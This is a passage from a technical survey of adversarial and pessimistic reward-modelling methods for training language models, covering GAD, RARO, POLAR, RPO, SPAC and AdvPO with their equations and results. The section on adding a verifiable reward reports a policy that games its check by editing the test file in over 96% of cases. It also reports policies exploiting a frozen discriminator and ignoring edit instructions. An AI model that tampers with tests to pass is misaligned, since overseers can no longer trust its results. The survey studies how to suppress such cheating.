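Gold answers supply such evidence only while they are better than the policy's answers. GPT-4 was a safe source of gold answers for the small models of 2023. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to use and would have to pay skilled people, whose answers may not be better either. In the summarisation experiments of Xu and colleagues, a model with 2 billion parameters already beat the human-written summaries in most comparisons, though the judge was a reward model. Once the policy's answers to a prompt are better than the gold answers, every new adversarial pair for that prompt has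 the wrong label, and further rounds only add more such pairs.

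## Adversarial training from gold answers without preference labels

Developers often have good answers but no worse ones to compare them with. A poetry archive contains no rejected drafts, and a company that queries a proprietary model receives only text, not the model's probabilities. A program also cannot check whether a poem or a financial analysis is right. In these settings, one can drop APO's preference term and train the reward model purely as a discriminator between gold answers and the policy's. Its score is then the whole reward.

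The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning on the gold answers. This teaches the model to predict each word from the gold words before it, but when the model is used, it has to continue its own text, where small errors can compound. An adversarial method instead trains the policy on its own answers. Cheng and colleagues judged that a reward model trained without the preference term was too poor to train a policy, but several groups have since trained policies this way.

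### Distilling a model that returns only text

Distillation trains a small model to behave like a larger one, the teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected replies from their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator using only the adversarial part of APO's loss, a Bradley–Terry loss in which the gold answer wins every pair.

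The policy trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. Because of the division, a group with scores between −9.1 and −9.0 can change the policy as much as one with scores between −1 and 1. A discriminator that completely separates gold answers from the policy's answers therefore still affects the policy through any small score differences among the policy's answers. As in APO, the discriminator's training pairs never compare two of the policy's answers.

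GAD updates both models on every batch, whereas APO alternates full passes. The experiments covered five policies with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The baseline was fine-tuning on the same teacher answers for the same three epochs. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the results against reference answers of its own. On 500 held-out chatbot prompts, the smallest and largest Qwen models did as follows:

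| Model | Score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before distillation | 45.8 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning | 47.5 | 318 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GAD | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for all five policies and on all four test sets. The larger model scored above its teacher, which is odd for a method that trains it to imitate. Length may explain part of this, since GAD's answers are a third longer than the teacher's and the judge's instructions list level of detail among the qualities to reward. The scale also distinguishes poorly between models, with only 1.7 points between an undistilled 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-5-Chat. Human judgments are better evidence, although people may also like longer answers.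 In almost all comparisons, annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the baseline's less than 30% of the time.

Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a fine-tuned policy, froze it, and then trained the policy against it. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, the policy remained stable for the whole run. This supports adversarial training, but the frozen discriminator had been trained on only one version of the policy and without human judgements, so it was probably easier to exploit than an ordinary reward model.

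The two models also have to start out evenly matched. GAD begins with a warm-up epoch that fine-tunes the policy on the teacher's answers and trains the discriminator to recognise them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, skipping the policy's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. A discriminator twice the policy's size did no better than one of equal size. *TAD* (2026), which applies adversarial distillation to robot control, has no separate discriminator warm-up and starts from a policy fine-tuned on different demonstrations.

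### Expert answers without a checker

Distillation is harder when the policy reasons before it answers and the gold data contains only answers. Fine-tuning would have to maximise the total probability of reaching the gold answer $y$ through any chain of reasoning $z$,

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y,z\mid x),$$

and nobody can compute that sum. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid it with the reward gradient from the previous section, which raises the score of gold answers and lowers that of the policy's. It requires only samples from the policy, whatever reasoning produced them.

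Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), replaces the numerical score with a critic that reasons in text. The critic reads a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and either names the expert's answer or declares a tie. There is no Bradley–Terry loss. GRPO trains the critic and the policy, which are the same language model in two roles, with these rewards on the mathematical tasks:

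| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic benefits from naming a winner only when it is more than 55% sure. The two sides' rewards total 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict, so the game is not zero-sum and both sides can settle on answers of similar quality. In a run on mathematical problems, ties rose to about 70% of verdicts after about 150 steps and stayed there.

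Cai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, DeepMath and writing poems on request. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematical problems. GPT-5 judged the poems against human originals from the Poetry Foundation.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poem beats the original, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
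| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO with gold answers as winners, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own probability of the gold answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO baseline uses the same kind of pairs as RARO but has no separate critic. It resembles SPIN, the self-play method in the next section. On Countdown, the baseline's accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third.

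The mathematical experiments are close to training with checkable rewards. The gold answers in DeepMath are the dataset's correct final answers, so a critic that outputs a tie when two answers match works much like an answer key. Poetry is a better test of learning without a checker. RARO has a large lead there, but the original poem still won three times out of four, and both the rewards and the validation scores oscillated during training.

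The ablations also suggest that old faults can return, a risk that APO runs when it retrains its reward model from scratch on current answers. RARO draws half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and after about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing wildly. Removing the store lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning (35.7%). *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a similar safeguard to GAD-style training. It keeps old answers, paired with the teacher's, for training the discriminator, but updates the policy with GRPO only on fresh ones.

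RARO's steps take 15% to 32% longer than those of reinforcement learning with a checker. RARO also needs more steps, because its critic must first learn to make useful judgments.

### Imitation as the optimum

A discriminator learns to recognise where an answer came from, which may have little to do with how good it is. The mathematics makes this objection precise. Let $\rho(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of gold answers. The discriminator that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss exactly has the score

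$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. The policy's average reward is then $c(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$, so the policy can do no better than reproduce the gold distribution. Suppose that the gold source gives one excellent answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. Leaving out the constant, this answer scores $\log 0.02 \approx -3.9$, while a mediocre answer that both give equally often scores 0. An ideal discriminator would therefore penalise a policy for being more consistently excellent than its source, and would teach it the source's faults in proportion.

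This divergence averages over the policy's own answers, which helps a small model because it is penalised little for leaving out gold answers it cannot produce. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has several peaks and a policy limited to one. GAD concentrated the policy's probability on one peak it could reach, while fine-tuning spread it across all the peaks and the gaps between them.

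Real discriminators are far from ideal and tend to use whatever feature most easily separates the two sources. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one to distinguish human stories from a policy's. Given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. They then gave the discriminator only another model's summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. Training became steadier and the stories scored better with a separate judge, but the developer had to decide which properties to imitate.

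The same work tested whether a discriminator can learn to recognise correctness. The policy had to repair faulty programs, and fixes by human programmers served as the gold answers. When trained only on the discriminator's score, the policy learned to make small edits as the humans did, but its fixes passed the tests no more often than before. The size of an edit is visible in every example, but correctness depends on what the program does when it runs.

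RARO provides some evidence on the other side, because its trained critic can compare two of the policy's own answers, where authorship offers no clue. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the critic choose one in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Random selection would have left it unchanged, so the critic tended to favour correct answers. The untrained model also gained from this selection, from 44.2% to 50.8%, so part of the ability was there before training. On poems, the same kind of selection left the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate at 25.0%, though the 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 17.2% to 21.9%. The critic was therefore most useful on problems with right or wrong answers, where a checker could have replaced it.

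### Adding a verifiable reward

If a discriminator is good at style and bad at correctness, one remedy is to take correctness from elsewhere. Damani and colleagues multiply the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(x,\phi(y)).$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a human wrote the answer, and $\phi(y)$ is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator takes as input. The discriminator is trained with the cross-entropy loss of the original GAN, and the policy with GRPO. An answer that fails the check gets zero reward even if it looks human-written, so the policy can become more accurate than the people it imitates.

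Their main comparison is with reinforcement learning on the check alone:

- On program repair, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 22,000 human fixes, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training on the check alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to.
- For stories, the check was whether a judge model preferred the policy's story to a human one. The combined reward raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, according to a different and stronger judge. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of human stories.
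- In a version of Countdown where the policy can cheat by editing the test file, the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and kept cheating at 1%. Training on the check alone produced cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty.

The KL penalty does little in the last case because it adds up differences token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A discriminator scores the whole answer. Cheating began to spread around step 30 and then declined. Damani and colleagues attribute the decline to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating answers as the policy's. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked much worse on this task, because a cheating answer still earned the point for passing.

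The imitation argument doesn't fully explain why the cheating rate fell so low. About 10% of the gold answers, which another language model wrote for this task, also cheat, so an exact imitator would cheat far more often than 1% of the time. The experiment shows that the discriminator can suppress a fault that is rare in the gold answers. If most of the gold answers had cheated, the discriminator would presumably have encouraged cheating.

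A second option is to use the signals one after the other. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) inserts an adversarial stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The policies are Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which answer questions about images. Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the gold answers for the adversarial stage. The discriminator scores the image description and the reasoning separately, each with its own Bradley–Terry loss, and the reward is a weighted average of the two scores. GRPO trains the policy in alternation with the discriminator, without a KL penalty, because the aim is to move away from the fine-tuned model.

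| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| After the adversarial stage | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then checkable rewards | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning, adversarial stage, then checkable rewards | 66.2% | 69.3% |

The adversarial stage barely changed accuracy by itself, which agrees with the program-repair result. Its benefit appeared only after training with checkable rewards, even though the baseline received extra steps of that training to compensate. Wang and colleagues suggest that matching the gold distribution gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. The choice of final training problems may also have contributed, because they kept only those that the adversarially trained model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. If the baseline trained on the same problems, some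 may have been too easy or too hard for it.

They also tried a discriminator that was not given the images. It could learn the phrasing and format of the gold answers but could not determine whether a description was true. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 62.3%, only half a point above the pipeline without an adversarial stage. Almost all of the gain thus depended on giving the discriminator enough information to judge the content.

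### A discriminator trained in advance

POLAR, the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, also trains a reward model to tell policies apart, but does so before the policy starts training. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In the first stage it learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both answers:

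$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)\big],$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from one model in a large pool and $b$ comes from another. This stage rewards recognising authorship and nothing else. A second stage corrects for that with answers that people have ranked, so POLAR does use preference labels, unlike GAD and RARO. The finished reward model then scores the policy's answers against gold references during PPO. The published procedure describes no further updates to it while the policy trains, which makes POLAR a fixed reward model and not an adversarial method.

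It nevertheless produced large gains. On 20 benchmarks, PPO with the 7-billion-parameter version raised the average of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.4% to 56.3%, while PPO with a conventional reward model ten times the size raised it to 49.6%. PPO raised the average of another policy, InternLM3-8B, from 56.5% to 63.2%, whereas fine-tuning on the same references left it at 56.4%. The score after PPO dropped to 60.8% when the reward model skipped the first stage, and to 59.7% when it also had no reference to compare with.

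The frozen discriminator in the GAD experiment failed within a few hundred steps, but POLAR succeeded with a reward model that stays fixed during PPO. That reward model was trained on outputs from many different policies and on human rankings, and it takes the gold answer as input when it scores a response. Any of these could make it harder to exploit. If they are enough to explain POLAR's success, updating the discriminator during training may contribute less to the benefit of gold answers than GAD's results suggest. Continuing to update POLAR's reward model during PPO, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the updates add.

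## Optimising against the worst reward that the preference data allow

Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and their scores differ most on answers unlike the ones that people compared. The usual pipeline keeps only the best-fitting function, and a policy trained on it drifts towards answers that this function overrates.

Pessimistic methods consider all the reward functions that are plausible given the preference data, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Suppose the data suggest a reward of 1.2 for answer A and 0.9 for answer B, with an uncertainty of 1.0 either way for A but only 0.1 for B. Ordinary training favours A, but a pessimistic method favours B, because A's reward could be as low as 0.2 while B's is at least 0.8. The adversary in such a method represents the uncertainty that the data leave about the reward.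 APO's adversary is meant to keep up with a changing policy, but the two kinds of method share most of their mathematics.

### Coverage of a single policy

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\underline{J}(\pi)$ its lowest average reward under any plausible function. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones and $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest $\underline{J}$, then for any target policy $\pi^\dagger$

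$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\underline{J}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\underline{J}(\pi^\dagger)\;=\;J(\pi^\dagger)-\Delta(\pi^\dagger),$$

where $\Delta(\pi^\dagger)$ is the most by which a plausible function can underrate the target. The policy therefore falls short of the target by at most the uncertainty about the target's own answers. Uncertainty about other answers does no harm, because they count only at their lowest plausible value. Ordinary training has no such protection. One badly overrated answer is enough to mislead it, so its guarantee requires data on everything that any policy might write.

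*SquareχPO* (2025) states that DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover all policies, because DPO lacks pessimism. It contrasts DPO with χPO, a variant from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that adds a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, and needs coverage of only one policy.

Even that condition can be hard to meet for text. Coverage is often measured by the largest ratio of the target's probability for an answer to its probability in the data. If the target makes each of 100 words 10% more likely than the data do, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. The theorems below use smaller coefficients, which account for a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to similar ones. They also assume that people's choices depend on a hidden score. When no such score exists, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*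 proves that coverage of a single policy is not enough for a guarantee.

### From a worst-case reward to DPO plus imitation

Finding the worst function in a confidence region is hard when the functions are neural networks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid the region by charging the adversary for a poor fit to the data:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

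The adversary chooses a reward function that gives the policy's answers low scores, but a function that contradicts the recorded votes has a high Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_R$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. (Liu and colleagues instead put a weight $\eta = 1/\lambda$ on the other terms.) The policy's scores are compared with those of answers from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, because the votes determine only differences between scores. The dataset has to cover the baseline's answers too, and the dataset's preferred answers are a natural choice of baseline.

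The next step swaps the maximum and the minimum. This leaves the value unchanged if the set of reward functions is compact and the objective is convex in the reward, or nearly so. Linear reward functions meet the convexity condition, but those that a neural network can represent may not. After the swap, the policy maximises a known reward under a KL penalty, and the solution from the DPO derivation applies. Its value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves

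$$\min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y_0)+\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

Now write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, the square bracket becomes $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)$ plus a constant, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ becomes the DPO loss. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the loss for regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

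$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the baseline's answers, so the computation no longer involves an adversary. It is DPO with some imitation of the preferred answers mixed in. Others had already combined preference losses with fine-tuning terms, and the derivation gives a reason why this could help. The imitation term pulls the policy towards text that the data cover. Changing $\beta$ in DPO doesn't do this, because it only changes how strongly each pair pushes the two answers apart.

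For the worst-case objective, Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap to any covered target policy. The bound scales as $C^2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ measures coverage, so halving it takes four times the data. The result extends to RPO under the convexity condition. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 445 at $R=3$, so it is more useful for predicting the rate of improvement than the error on a real dataset.

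### A three-answer example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The data consist of one vote for $a$ over $b$, with no comparisons involving $c$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
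| The policy with the lowest RPO loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\log\Big(1+\big(\pi(b)/\pi(a)\big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

The loss reaches zero once $\pi(b)=0$, however the policy divides the remaining probability between $a$ and $c$. The policy can put half of it on $c$, which makes the policy worse than before training. RPO adds a multiple of $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss, and this term is lowest at $\pi(a)=1$.

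The DPO loss permits the outcome in the example, but training would not produce it in so simple a case. If the policy had a separate adjustable number for each answer, gradient descent on the DPO loss would raise $a$'s number, lower $b$'s and leave $c$'s unchanged. The probability of $c$ would then shrink towards zero as that of $a$ grew. But a language model uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update on $a$ and $b$ can also raise the probability of $c$.

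RPO also does not fix DPO's overfitting to unanimous votes, and its imitation term pushes the policy in the same direction. The theorem rules out this overfitting by bounding the rewards, but the practical loss does not bound them.

### RPO against DPO

The experiments repeated the training of two openly available chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, but added the imitation term with $\eta=0.005$. The Mistral model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench scores answers in conversations on a scale from 1 to 10.

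| Model and test | Before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO was ahead in every row, though plain DPO accounted for most of the improvement. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons and has a sampling error of up to 4 points, so neither is clearly different from a tie.

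Liu and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred answers during training. It kept falling under DPO, which they regard as a symptom of over-optimisation, and stayed notably higher under RPO. But RPO's imitation term directly rewards the policy for giving those answers a high probability, so we would expect this result even if the policy's own answers were no better.

### APO's game has the same solution

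Turning the two KL limits in the objective of *Adversarial Preference Optimization* into penalties gives

$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{gold}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

This is RPO's objective after the swap, with gold answers as the baseline and $\beta_2$ in place of $\lambda$. If both averages run over the same prompts, the same algebra applies, and the exact solution minimises the DPO loss on the human pairs plus $\beta/\beta_2$ times the fine-tuning loss on the gold answers. Solving APO's stated game would therefore not require a separate reward model or alternating updates.

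APO as tested does not solve this game exactly, because with the Bradley–Terry loss the updates to the reward model and the policy no longer optimise the same quantity, and because it makes at most a few passes. It may therefore do better or worse than the exact solution. APO's reward model also scores the policy's answers to further prompts, while DPO with imitation would use only the prompts that have preference pairs or gold answers.

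Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that APO still suffers from over-optimisation because its policy maximises an estimated reward in the inner step, unlike a method that searches for the worst reward there. This objection doesn't apply to APO's objective under the convexity condition, because the order of the two steps doesn't change the solution. It still applies to APO's training procedure, which keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

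### SPAC: a new adversary for every round

Self-play with adversarial critic (SPAC), by Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, takes the game a step closer to APO by having the policy write new answers in each round. Its theoretical version alternates two updates. A critic $f_t$, which is a reward function, first minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y_\pi)-f(x,y')\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R(f),$$

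where $y_\pi$ is a new answer from the current policy $\pi_t$ and $y'$ is an answer from the data. The policy then shifts towards what the critic scores highly, $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{f_t/\beta}$.

Earlier theoretical methods with comparable guarantees needed a lower bound on the reward of every answer. SPAC's critic has to be pessimistic only about the policy's average reward, which is much easier to achieve with a large model.

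The policy update can be solved for the critic. Up to a constant for each prompt, $f_t=\beta\,\ell_t$ with $\ell_t(y)=\log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Substituting this into the critic's objective turns the two updates into one loss for the next policy:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t(y_\pi)-\ell_t(y')\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\ell_t(y_l)\big)\big].$$

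The bracketed term on the left makes the policy's own answers less probable and answers from the data more probable. The other term is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference.

With $n$ comparisons and $T$ rounds, Ji and colleagues prove that the gap to the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$(C\kappa+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}{T}}.$$

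Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\kappa$ grows with the bound $R$ on the rewards. $C$ measures only how well the data cover the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The remaining error shrinks with more comparisons and more rounds, but three rounds reduce the second term by only 42% compared with one.

The guarantee needs a $\lambda$ that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which makes training numerically unstable. The experiments therefore put the adversarial term inside a log-sigmoid and set $\lambda=1$. They also use the average of the preferred and rejected answers as the comparison:

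$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell_t(y_w)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell_t(y_l)-\beta\ell_t(y_\pi)\Big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\ell_t(y_l)\big).$$

APO's reward-model loss becomes almost identical when the reward is DPO's log-ratio. With $\ell(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell(y_{\text{gold}})-\beta\ell(y_\pi)\big)-\beta_2\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell(y_w)-\beta\ell(y_l)\big).$$

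SPAC and APO use different comparison answers, since SPAC needs no gold answers beyond the preference data. SPAC measures each round's changes from the previous round's policy, so nothing ties the policy to the original model, whereas APO keeps the same reference policy throughout. SPAC uses a single network as both policy and reward model, while APO trains a separate reward model, which can score any number of new answers and rank them against one another before the policy learns from them. Apart from what it learns from the human pairs, SPAC's policy learns only to make its own answers less probable than those in the data.

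### SPIN and SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter model

SPAC reduces to two familiar methods in special cases. With a single round and $\lambda\to\infty$, only the preference term matters, and the result is DPO. With $\lambda=0$ and gold answers as the comparison, the result is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024. SPIN uses no human preferences and applies a DPO-type loss to pairs in which the gold answer beats an answer by the previous round's policy. It is APO without the separate reward model and the preference term. Like the discriminators trained on gold answers alone, it pushes the policy to imitate those answers.

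Ji and colleagues compared the methods in 2024 on a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. SPIN and SPAC ran for three rounds, and SPAC used a different third of UltraFeedback in each. DPO trained twice on the whole dataset. SPIN used the dataset's preferred answers as reference answers. The scores are averages over six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

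| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

The starting model scored 60.10 and DPO 61.95. SPIN lost almost all of its initial gain by the third round, and the similar DPO baseline in the RARO experiments also got worse with repetition. SPAC kept improving, although its last round added little. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism reduces overfitting to the training data and so limits forgetting. The mathematics results fit this explanation. UltraFeedback contains no mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 39.7% to 36.0% under DPO but ended at 40.9% under SPAC.

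These benchmarks do not measure whether people prefer the answers, which is what the training is meant to improve. About half of SPAC's gain over the starting model comes from the truthfulness test. All runs used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the averages would vary by chance. The comparison also lacks a version of DPO that runs for three rounds and updates its reference policy each time, so SPAC's lead over DPO could come from the repeated rounds as much as from the adversarial term.

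### The cost of caution

Pessimistic methods can reject good answers for lack of evidence. If the true reward of $c$ in the three-answer example were 2, it would be the best answer by far, but RPO would still put all its probability on $a$. This caution is sometimes justified, but a method that assigns low rewards to all unfamiliar answers may leave the policy close to where it started. Much of the later work tries to make the adversary less severe while keeping it useful.

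Zhang and colleagues do so by treating errors in the reward model as a property of the whole model. A reward model typically multiplies a list of features $h(x,y)$, computed by its last layer, by a vector of weights $w$. Their method, AdvPO, assumes that the features are sound and that only the weights are uncertain. It summarises the features of all answers in the preference data in a matrix $M$, and estimates the uncertainty of a score as

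$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{h(x,y)^\top M^{-1}h(x,y)}.$$

This is small when the answer resembles those in the data and large when it doesn't, and $b$ sets the confidence level of the estimate. The theory behind the estimate assumes an infinitely wide network, but in a test with a larger model as the gold standard, the estimate still rose as the ordinary reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores.

The obvious use of $U$ is to subtract it from every answer's reward. AdvPO instead looks for the single weight vector, within the uncertainty, that is worst for the policy's average. This reduces the average reward by

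$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of reference answers. If one answer departs from the data in some direction and another departs equally in the opposite direction, no single set of weights can underrate both, and their contributions to $g$ cancel. A separate penalty on each answer would count both in full. The reference answers also direct the policy towards known good text, and the penalty vanishes if the policy's average features match theirs.

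Zhang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the answers. Each cell shows the percentage of wins, ties and losses for AdvPO:

| AdvPO against | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
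| PPO with a separate penalty on each answer | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO leads plain PPO by 57 points on summaries, but by only 16 when PPO also has the reference answers. Without reference answers, AdvPO loses to the full method by 57 points, as plain PPO does. Much of the improvement on summaries therefore seems to come from good reference answers, with a smaller contribution from pessimism. Imitation plays a similar role in RPO. On the dialogues, where the reference answers vary in quality, AdvPO's leads are all modest.

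### An adversary that alters the preference data

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, apply the worst case to the preferences themselves. The policy commits to its answers, and the adversary responds with the distribution of preferences that suits the policy least, within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the data:

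$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P:\,W(P,\hat P)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log\sigma\big(R_\pi(y_w)-R_\pi(y_l)\big)\big].$$

$\hat P$ is the recorded data, and $R_\pi$ is the reward implied by the policy, as in DPO. Chu and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial methods, including APO, often have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice, and that their training may cycle unstably. They prove that their own game has an equilibrium and that alternating best responses converge to it.

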